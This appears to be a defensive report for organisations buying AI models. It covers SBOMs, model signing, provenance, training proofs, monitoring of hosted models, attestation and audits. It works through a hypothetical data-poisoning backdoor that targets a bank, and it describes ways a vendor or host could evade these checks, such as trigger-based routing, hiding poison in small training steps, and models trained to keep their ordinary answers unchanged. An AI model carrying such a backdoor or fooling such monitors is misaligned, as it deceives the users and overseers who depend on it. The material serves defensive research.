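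This kind of search finds only flaws that somebody has already reported, so a search on the day of purchase would miss a backdoor that nobody has discovered yet. A signed SBOM can also be wrong. CISA explains that the author's signature shows that nobody has altered the document, but leaves checking its accuracy and completeness out of scope.

### The G7 list for AI

The general elements of a software bill of materials (SBOM) apply to AI products, but they include no fields specific to models or datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, a 2025 paper on extending SBOMs to AI, points out that existing formats don't capture details such as where a dataset came from or a model's successive rounds of training.

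In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* to fill this gap. It lists elements to add to a general SBOM, grouped into seven clusters.

| Cluster | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The SBOM itself, including its author, date, format and signature |
| System-level properties | The whole product, including its components, data flows and intended use |
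| Models | Each model's identity, origin, training and limitations |
| Datasets | Each dataset's identity, contents and origin |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | Security controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Measurements of security and operation, such as robustness and uptime |

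Under the guidance, each model's entry should include a name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, hash, licence and links to further documents. It should also include the model's architecture, size, inputs, outputs and training methods. The description should cover lineage, such as the base model behind a fine-tune, and the producer field can list every company that took part in training.

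The dataset fields include a name, description, identifier, hash, licence, level of sensitivity and statistics about the contents. They also list the software used to prepare the data and any earlier dataset it was derived from. For provenance, the SBOM should record the data's sources, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how any synthetic data was generated.

With a full set of answers, Larkfield would know who supplied every part of its coding assistant. But a vendor can fill in the fields without revealing much. The model hash may cover only the weights and not the chat template, and the training field may contain only a link to a model card (the description that developers publish with a model).

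The elements are also voluntary, according to the G7 group, although some countries' laws may demand some of the same information. The group adds that an AI SBOM is not sufficient by itself and should feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

### How complete are AI SBOMs?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation, to generate AI software bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool also scored each bill for completeness. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7.

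Every SBOM included the model's name and version, and 73 per cent included a licence. Only 39 per cent named any datasets, and the field for training information was always empty. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22 per cent) contained more than placeholder text. A buyer who checked only that the description field was filled in would have accepted almost every SBOM.

Some of the missing information exists elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) found that the same tool reported no energy figures for an OLMo 2 model, although the paper the tool had identified for that model gave them. The study then examined the documentation of 26 code-writing models for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, transparency and working conditions. The model cards alone scored an average of 1.77 out of 5, and following their links raised the average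 to 2.82.

These scores measure how much developers disclosed, and many of the 20 aspects have little to do with sabotage. They are still a reason why a buyer should read the linked documents before deciding that a vendor has disclosed nothing. Xu and colleagues also found documents that described a different version or variant of the model, so the buyer has to check that each document applies to the model it is buying.

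A model's page may also leave out some of the models it was built from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found 86 patterns of reuse, such as combinations of merging and further training, that did not appear in the models' declared metadata. It proposes recovering some of this information from the model's files.

### How model signing works

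A hash can show that a file has changed, but not who published it. A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works in four steps:

1. The vendor's software computes a hash of every file in the release, such as the weights, tokenizer and configuration.
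2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the vendor should have, and the vendor publishes the signature with the model.
4. The buyer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the vendor's public key.

If someone alters a listed file, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. Altering the manifest to hide the change will make the signature check fail.

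Private keys are a nuisance to store, and anyone who steals one can sign files as the vendor. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign without storing one. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to the signature. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that the service recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021.

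The buyer still has to know whose signature to expect. Mir2k, the account that hid a trojan in two models on Hugging Face, could have signed both, and the signatures would have been valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore instructs the buyer to specify the publisher's identity when verifying a model. The buyer should get that identity from somewhere other than the download page, which an impostor may control.

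A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which they expect people to edit. An attacker can alter the template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it whenever the model runs prevents this.

Many buyers don't check model signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking the signatures during download is still manual. If a company's servers fetch and load models automatically, it gets no benefit from the signatures unless someone adds that check.

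### The file people run is often not the file the developer signed

Many users run a quantised copy made by a volunteer, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who published it, not that it is faithful to the original. Somebody has to repeat the quantising and get exactly the same file to prove that.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model files. For 148 of those, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data, the statistics that guide how the weights are rounded. But no repository recorded everything needed to repeat the rounding, because all of them omitted details such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings.

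These details matter because quantising software divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Computers can round the intermediate results of that search differently, which sometimes changes the scale and therefore the file. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the common 4-bit versions. When they added the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors.

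The problem looks fixable, because one compiler setting gave identical results on every platform that Liu and Tsai tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 per cent. Publishers would have to adopt that setting and record the other details.

Accepting a close match instead of an exact one would be risky. In a draft internet standard for attesting models, Sharif proposes signing both the original and the quantised weights. According to Liu and Tsai, the draft also records how much error to tolerate in each layer. They warn that an attacker could keep a carefully aimed edit within these limits, and one of their own edits evaded the statistical test they had designed. Even an exact match shows only that the quantising was honest, because an honestly quantised copy of malicious weights would also match.

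### Recording how a vendor built a model

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for recording how software was built. The system that turns source code into a finished program writes a provenance record, which lists who ran the build, what process they used and what went into it. The customer compares the record with what it expected. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for AI models too. For a model, the training run is the equivalent of the build, and the inputs include the base model, datasets and training code.

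How far the customer can trust the record depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's *Build* guide defines four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build system that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A build system that isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of its reach | Tampering during the build, including by insiders |

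An attack in May 2026 showed why the difference between levels 2 and 3 matters. According to SLSA (2026), attackers published 84 malicious files as part of TanStack, a collection of web-development tools. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. The attackers had left malicious code in a cache (a store of reusable files) that TanStack's release process later loaded. The code stole a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish and sign the files.

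The resulting provenance records were valid and correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. A customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the files. Some reports said the packages had level 3 records, but the build system lacked the isolation that level 3 requires, and that isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache. The release runs had also failed, and SLSA says an alert for files published during failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

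Another defence is an independent rebuild, in which somebody else builds the program from the same source code on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, any difference between the two files reveals the tampering. But neither a rebuild nor a level 3 record shows that the source code, or a model's training data, is harmless.

### Accurate records of a poisoned model

Suppose the company that makes Larkfield's coding assistant buys 20,200 code samples from a data supplier. A contractor at the supplier wrote 200 of them to mention Larkfield and leave out the permission check. Neither company knows. The supplier reviews the samples, misses the problem and publishes the dataset's hash.

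The vendor confirms the hash of a well-known base model and fine-tunes it on an isolated system that meets level 3. The system signs a record of the base model, dataset, code and finished weights. The vendor fills in every field of the G7 list, signs the complete release and sends it to the bank, and the bank checks everything.

| Record | What the bank correctly concludes | Why the backdoor is still there |
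|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | The vendor used exactly the data that the supplier had reviewed | The reviewers had already missed the poison |
| Provenance record | The training run used the listed inputs, and nobody interfered with it | The model learned the backdoor from one of those inputs |
| AI SBOM | The vendor has named every component and supplier | The dataset's name and source don't reveal what 200 of its samples teach |
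| Signature | The files came from the vendor, and nobody has changed them | The vendor signed a model that already contained the backdoor |

The bank would find no false statements in the paperwork. Asking for more detailed paperwork of the same kind would help only if it led someone to read the samples that mention Larkfield.

### What the records make possible

The same records would expose many other attacks. The bank's check would fail if an employee of the company that hosts the download replaced the weights with a sabotaged copy, or if someone altered the chat template a month later.

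Hashes can also reveal a version made for one victim. A dishonest vendor might sell a backdoored copy to Larkfield and clean weights to everyone else, and sign both. If the vendor has to publish the hash of each release, or if customers compare theirs, the bank will notice that its copy is different. The vendor could claim that it had customised the copy, but would then have to explain how.

These records may help most after someone discovers the poison. Suppose a year later another customer of the data supplier finds the 200 samples and publishes a warning. Larkfield can search its AI SBOMs for the dataset and find the coding assistant and two other affected products within minutes. The vendor can trace every model it trained on the data, and other companies can trace the fine-tunes they made from those models. If the supplier recorded who wrote each sample, it can also look for the contractor's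 work in other datasets.

The signature remains valid after someone discovers a problem with the model, so the bank needs another way to learn about it. For ordinary software, producers issue machine-readable security advisories that customers can automatically match against their SBOMs. The G7 list has a field that could link a model to such advisories, but someone has to issue them.

Tracing also fails if any link in the chain is missing. Only 39 per cent of the SBOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated named a dataset. If each SBOM in a chain of three models independently had a 39 per cent chance of naming a dataset, all three would do so in only about 6 per cent of chains. The figure for real chains may be higher or lower, but Xu and colleagues cite a study of 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, in which 62.3 per cent had at least one component with no declared licence.

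Searching by hash alone would also miss some models, because a dataset gets a new hash when a vendor removes duplicates from it or mixes it with another. The SBOM therefore has to record which earlier datasets the new one came from, as the G7 guidance recommends.

### Repeating the training

Everything so far depends on the vendor telling the truth about what it used. A dishonest vendor could plant a backdoor with 200 extra training samples and leave them off the list. A buyer who suspects the vendor needs evidence about the training itself.

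The most direct way to check a training record is to repeat the training. The larger Olmo 3 model, whose data and code are public, took 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating all of it would cost about $2.8 million. Repeating only the nine days of post-training would cost about $440,000, and a small fine-tune would cost far less. A buyer could realistically pay an auditor to repeat a fine-tune if the vendor agreed to share the data.

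The result would probably not match exactly, because training involves far more arithmetic than quantising and small rounding differences between computers accumulate. The auditor would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a backdoor that changes only a few neurons might fall within that limit.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a cheaper check. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and records which examples it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, Wₜ, repeats the next k training steps and gets the weights W′. It accepts that stretch of training if the result is close enough to the trainer's next checkpoint:

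‖W′ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences. To save time, the verifier repeats only some stretches, typically those in which the weights changed most.

Proof-of-learning was meant to help a developer prove that it had trained a model, which a thief with a copy of the weights had not done. A forger would supposedly need as much computing as the real trainer to invent a convincing training history. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) attacked the scheme with forged histories, taking advantage of original rules that let a forger modify the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined histories that pass verification despite containing at least one step that honest training could not have produced.

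A dishonest vendor is in a better position than a thief, because most of its training history is real. It could plant the backdoor in small training steps, because the verifier repeats the large ones. A verifier that picks stretches of training at random is harder to evade, but if the vendor tampered with one of 1,000 stretches, a verifier that repeated ten would have only a 1 per cent chance of picking it. If the vendor spread the poison over 250 stretches, the chance of picking at least one would be about 94 per cent, but the change in each might then be within the tolerance.

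### Checking which data the vendor used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of model weights.

One of their tools requires the trainer to commit to a random seed before training begins, in a way that the verifier can check. The seed is a number from which software can generate the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its examples, both of which are usually random. A trainer who could choose the seed afterwards could look for one that fit a false training history.

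Their other tool relies on a model temporarily fitting recent examples unusually well. Suppose the vendor says it trained the model on a certain code sample between the fifth and sixth checkpoints. The verifier can test how well each checkpoint predicts the sample. If the sixth does no better than expected without training on the sample, the vendor probably didn't use it then.

In experiments, these procedures caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning, along with others. They improve checks on whether a vendor used the data it listed. Finding data left off the list is harder, because the verifier needs a copy of an example to test whether the model was trained on it, and two hundred unlisted samples might leave little other trace.

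### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of which program ran on which inputs. If a vendor trains a model this way, the buyer can rely on the hardware's signature instead of the vendor's word, and an auditor doesn't have to repeat the training or see the data.

Erfan and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. AICert links the training settings, hashes of the datasets and the finished model in a record backed by secure hardware. Laminator uses hardware to certify statements about a model's properties, and Atlas records a model's history from one stage to the next. A related system, AIBoMGen, generates and signs an AI SBOM during training, so nobody has to reconstruct it from a model card afterwards.

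Hardware attestation is probably the most practical way to prove how a large model was trained, because nobody has to repeat the training. But the vendor must use suitable hardware from the start, and the buyer must trust the chip's maker and the security of its design. The record also covers only what happened inside the hardware, so a sample that somebody poisoned beforehand would appear as a legitimate input.

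### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a vendor could use one to prove that a particular dataset and training program produced a particular model, while keeping the data and weights secret. The buyer wouldn't have to trust the vendor or its chips.

But such a proof takes a lot of computation, because the vendor has to turn every calculation into a form that the proof can cover. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving the full training of a modern language model "prohibitively expensive". It reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days.

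Researchers have since reduced the computation these proofs require by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the training of an adapter. Liang and colleagues leave out the training and prove only how well the finished model does on a test.

| System | What it proves | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, smaller adapter | Adapter training | 16.8 seconds per step | 0.18 seconds for the final proof |
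| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, adapter of twice the rank | Adapter training | 31.2 seconds per step | Not given separately |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | A test result | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 13 billion parameters | A test result | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

Proving 10,000 training steps for the smaller adapter would take about 47 hours, which is slow but conceivable for a buyer with a serious reason to distrust the vendor. The proof also links the training to the data's recorded provenance and usage rules.

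In the system from Liang and colleagues, the vendor first commits to a set of weights, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then chooses the test prompts, and the vendor proves the model's score on them. Because the prompts arrive after the commitment, the vendor can't tune the model to pass. The reported times cover the model's main operations, measured separately on texts of 512 tokens. The proof applies to a rounded copy of the weights.

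This could help a buyer test a model whose weights it isn't allowed to see. Although its name includes "proof of training", the proof doesn't show what data the vendor used. Like any other test, it would miss the Larkfield backdoor if none of the auditor's prompts mentioned the bank.

### The data still has to be judged

If the vendor could prove every step of the fine-tune that produced Larkfield's assistant, the bank would know that nobody had edited a few neurons after training or used unlisted samples. Inspecting the data would then be much more worthwhile. For example, the bank could run the entire dataset through the model, as Banerjee proposes, without worrying that someone had removed the poison first.

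Somebody would still have to recognise the poisoned data. A search for the bank's name would find the 200 samples, but the bank would have a much harder time spotting a trigger it hadn't thought of, or data like the pro-Reagan answers.

The proof would also cover only the training done on top of the base model. To rule out a backdoor in the base model itself, the bank would need similar evidence from its developer, covering perhaps trillions of tokens of pretraining data. No zero-knowledge system has come close to proving a training run of that size, and even with a perfect proof, the bank would have far more text to check than anyone could read.

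## What can be checked when the model is only available as a service?

A customer of a hosted model can check whether the model's behaviour has changed and sometimes whether it is the model the host advertises. Both checks compare samples of answers, so they work best on changes that affect many prompts. The customer can't scan the weights, compare them with a base model's or verify a file's signature, because it never receives the files.

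A malicious or compromised host could change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters between requests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that it could also alter individual answers to steer a client's decisions. The host knows which account sent each request, so it could in principle give Larkfield a different model from everyone else.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A company that rents a Llama model may want to know whether the host is running the weights Meta released. Comparing single answers won't settle this, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested two models on 100 prompts with the randomness turned off, and the hosts' answers still never exactly matched those of a local copy. Differences in hardware and software probably explain the mismatch.

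Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers instead. The customer sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates:

D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

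S is the average similarity between answers to the same prompt, calculated within each set and across the two. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If answers match in 12 positions on average within the trusted set, 14 within the service's set and 11 across them, D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To see whether chance could explain this, the software repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates D. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a D at least as large, the software reports a difference.

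A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median power was 77.4 per cent against models the researchers had quantised (stored at lower numerical precision) or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). It was much less likely to detect a small reduction in precision. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

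In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine companies for less than $1 per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. All the services from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the researchers say they told none of the companies about the work before publishing it.

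A failed test doesn't show that a host was dishonest. Quantising, a software error or an undisclosed setting could all cause one.

### When only some of the answers come from another model

A host can make substitution harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a model's answers with those of a quantised version, model equality testing detected the substitution no better than chance.

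Honest hosts make detection harder too, because they choose different settings for the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs its own copy of that model and gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how improbable token t is under the model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ if the model wrote the text, and σₜ² is the variance. The auditor adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of a host's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote part of the batch.

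With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 apparently honest services. Model equality testing detected nothing when the researchers calibrated it to tolerate the same range of settings. But in one test, where the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, *API-TAIL* also detected nothing, even with 400 requests.

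This method needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't audit a reseller of a closed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only access to the official service. It repeatedly asks the reseller and the official service to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list, and compares the answers, since different models tend to pick different options. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced, and detection rates were high across 16 models. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to the tools that hosted agents choose.

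Unofficial resellers deserve particular suspicion. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models sold by three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks are evidence that a different model was substituted, but not proof.

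### Watching for changes over time

The customer of a closed vendor can't compare the model with a trusted copy, but it can compare the service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this hourly for more than four months on 189 services. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities the service reported for the most likely tokens. At the prices they assumed, this costs about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

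They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they watched. When they asked four companies about some of the earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method has limited reach because only 23 per cent of the services they could access through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reported probabilities.

A later method needs only the model's text output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so the model always gives the same token. The method sends five such prompts three times each. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model has a 25 per cent chance of giving the same token all three times on one prompt, and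 about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five.

This method found lasting changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. Together AI's public list of changes explained one of them. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. A customer could have kept asking for the old model by its full name and received answers from the new one.

Monitoring can also catch faults the vendor missed. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

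### Pinned versions and notice of changes

Many vendors let customers request a pinned version, which is supposed to stay the same. The 2025 study detected no change in one such version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, between June and December of that year. A buyer can test a pinned version before using it and test the next one before switching. But the buyer can't directly verify the vendor's promise that a pinned version won't change, and that promise may not cover hidden instructions or filters. Pinning also doesn't protect against a backdoor that was there from the start.

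Monitoring is more useful when the vendor announces changes to the model. If an alarm coincides with an announced update, the buyer can repeat its tests and record a new baseline. Otherwise, the buyer can ask the vendor about a specific result on a specific date.

### Why these tests can miss a rare trigger

Like any other test with prompts, a comparison of answers can't directly reveal the Larkfield backdoor if none of the prompts mention the bank.

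Planting a backdoor usually disturbs the model's other behaviour a little, so a sensitive monitor might detect the update that introduced it. In laboratory tests, both newer monitoring methods could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though changes made through adapters were harder to detect. But an attacker can train the model to keep its ordinary answers the same. Lamerton and Roger did this with their secretly loyal models, whose predictions on everyday conversations stayed extremely close to the original model's. Nobody seems to have tested the monitors on such a model.

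Even if a monitor detected a change in the model, its alarm would not show whether the change was a planted backdoor or an ordinary update. If the backdoor was already there when monitoring began, there would be no change to detect. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) warns that a model's publisher could wait to use the trigger until a customer had launched its own product.

A dishonest host could send every prompt containing "Larkfield" to a second, sabotaged model, or add a hidden instruction to those prompts. The main model would be unchanged, so it would pass every comparison.

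The bank can look for this by sending the same coding tasks with its own name and with several invented ones, then comparing the answers statistically. Names can affect answers for innocent reasons, so the bank should first measure how much the answers vary among the invented names. Repeating the test from an account with no visible link to the bank could reveal special treatment of its main account. The prompts should resemble ordinary work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest host that recognises an audit can send those requests to the genuine model.

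### The changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, insiders reportedly altered a live AI service without changing its weights. Early on 14 May, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. One user had asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

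xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's hidden instructions, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company already required a review of such changes, but whoever made this one had got round it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Chauvin and colleagues count three such incidents that year, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

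xAI promised stricter reviews and published Grok's instructions, according to The Decoder (2025). Publication lets outsiders look for suspicious text, but they still have to trust that the service is running the published version.

The May change had no secret trigger, and the public noticed it within hours because it affected so many conversations. An instruction to leave out permission checks whenever a prompt mentioned Larkfield would have been just as easy to add, but far fewer people could have noticed it. Neither change would have altered a hash of the weights.

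### Proof of which model is running

The kind of secure hardware that can record how a vendor trained a model can also show what a host is running. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that the processor signs a hash of the loaded software, and the customer compares this hash with the expected one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's recent chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that run large models.

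The slowdown is modest. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way, the hardware handled 2.9 per cent less text with 64 requests at once and 15 per cent less with one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports almost no slowdown for a model with 70 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting hosts to adopt the system.

Apple has used attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, its service for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's devices send data only to servers that prove they are running publicly listed software, according to an Apple announcement quoted by Willison (2024). The design also aims to make it difficult to target a chosen user, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which covers the service's extension to Google's data centres, says the company checks the most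 sensitive components using hardware from at least two independent suppliers.

Attestation is most useful when the customer can work out the expected hash, as it can with open weights and public software. With a closed model, Imamura notes, the customer learns only that something with a particular hash is running, and can't tell whether it contains a backdoor. As with downloaded models, customers can compare hashes with each other to spot a version made for one of them, and a new hash would reveal a change. The hash has to cover the hidden instructions and the software that directs requests, or the host could make a change like the one to Grok without altering the hash.

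Imamura proposes that vendors also run automated audits inside protected hardware. The hardware would sign the results without revealing the product. The demonstration ran a standard security checker on ordinary program code, but no comparable checker can show that a large model's weights are free of backdoors. A vendor could also run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones, so the customer should choose the audit.

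Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation doesn't extend to some of the specialised AI chips that large hosts use. Song proposes instead a zero-knowledge proof that an answer came from a model and hidden instructions that the vendor had committed to in advance. Producing one proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At its default settings, the system tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, because Song designed it to catch hosts that substitute cheaper models. The proof would not reveal a backdoor in the model that the vendor committed to.

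### A closed vendor or an unknown download?

The table compares a model from a reputable closed vendor with open weights from a source the buyer knows nothing about.

| Question | Reputable closed vendor | Open weights from an unknown source |
|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer inspect the model? | No, it can only test the answers | Yes, but current scanners miss many backdoors |
| Can the model change after testing? | Yes, possibly without notice | No, if the buyer keeps its own copy |
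| Can the supplier single out one customer? | Yes, at any time | Only with a trigger planted in advance or a special copy |
| Who guards the model against tampering? | The vendor's security staff | Nobody the buyer can identify, until the buyer takes over |
| What happens when someone finds a problem? | The vendor can fix it for everyone at once | The buyer has to hear about it and replace its copy |
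| What does the supplier stand to lose? | Its customers and reputation | Perhaps only an anonymous account |

A customer of a closed vendor depends on the vendor's internal security, and the Grok incidents show that an insider can get past a review process. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes an attack that is harder to notice, in which an employee adds a backdoor to the training data and deletes the poisoned examples after training. A customer has little chance of discovering this on its own.

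A buyer can inspect weights from an unknown source, but how much this helps depends on the buyer's skills and the available tools. A buyer without specialist staff may be able to compare a chat template with the official one, but probably won't find a backdoor in the weights. A reputable vendor is probably safer for that buyer, since it has more to lose and employs people to prevent sabotage.

A buyer with the necessary skills can do better than either by downloading open weights directly from a well-known developer. The buyer then knows who made the model and can inspect it and keep it unchanged. If the model is too large for the buyer's own machines, the buyer can pay a host to run it and check the host's answers against those of a trusted copy, perhaps run briefly on rented hardware.

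## What can a buyer demand through contracts, audits and the law?

A buyer can negotiate any terms its vendor will accept, but a small customer usually has to take the vendor's standard terms, and the law so far adds little. Most of the documents that vendors offer as reassurance describe how the company manages its work and contain little about what is in the training data or the weights. Contracts and audits are more useful for limiting who can tamper with a model and making sure customers hear about it if somebody does.

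### What governments advise

In October 2025, agencies from Australia and seven other countries published voluntary joint guidance on AI supply chains, and they updated it in March 2026. The guidance suggests questions a buyer can ask, such as where the vendor gets its training data, how it knows that nobody has tampered with the data, and how it checks that a saved model is safe to load.

The guidance tells buyers to find out who their vendor's own suppliers are, obtain an AI software bill of materials (SBOM) and raise security requirements early enough to write them into the contract. It suggests a right to audit the vendor, limits on training with the customer's data, an agreed division of responsibilities and a requirement that suppliers report incidents. After delivery, the buyer should keep outside data on isolated machines until it has tested the data, and keep a register of the model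 versions it has approved.

This is good advice against the attacks researchers have found so far. A bank that loaded only approved versions would not have run the templates that Mir2k altered after uploading its models to Hugging Face.

The advice on backdoors is weaker. The guidance recommends pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to reduce the effects of poisoning, but doesn't explain how a buyer would know whether this has worked. It also doesn't describe a satisfactory answer to the questions it suggests for vendors, so if a vendor replied that it uses trusted suppliers and automated filters, the buyer would have no standard for judging that answer.

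### What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates cover

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how well a company controls its systems and protects its customers' data. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

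The auditor mostly examines samples of records. If the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every software change, the auditor might pick 25 changes and look for the approvals. This could be good evidence that the vendor guards against tampering by an insider, if the same rule applies to training data and weights.

The vendor decides which systems the audit report covers. The auditor may test who can alter the training data if the report covers the storage that holds it, but a report that covers only the service customers log in to is no evidence about training. The buyer can check the coverage in the report's system description and list of tests, and should also look for suppliers that the vendor has left out of the audit, such as a data contractor. The "processing integrity" criteria mainly concern whether a system processes data completely and accurately, and none of them deals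 specifically with backdoors.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company hires a certification body, which audits its policies and records, returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years. The standard is more relevant to poisoning than SOC 2 because its controls include recording where data came from, checking data quality and managing suppliers.

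But the auditor checks whether the company has a suitable process and follows it. The vendor of Larkfield's coding assistant could pass the audit with an accurate record of its poisoned code samples. A company can also leave out controls it considers irrelevant if it gives reasons, so the buyer should ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the omitted controls.

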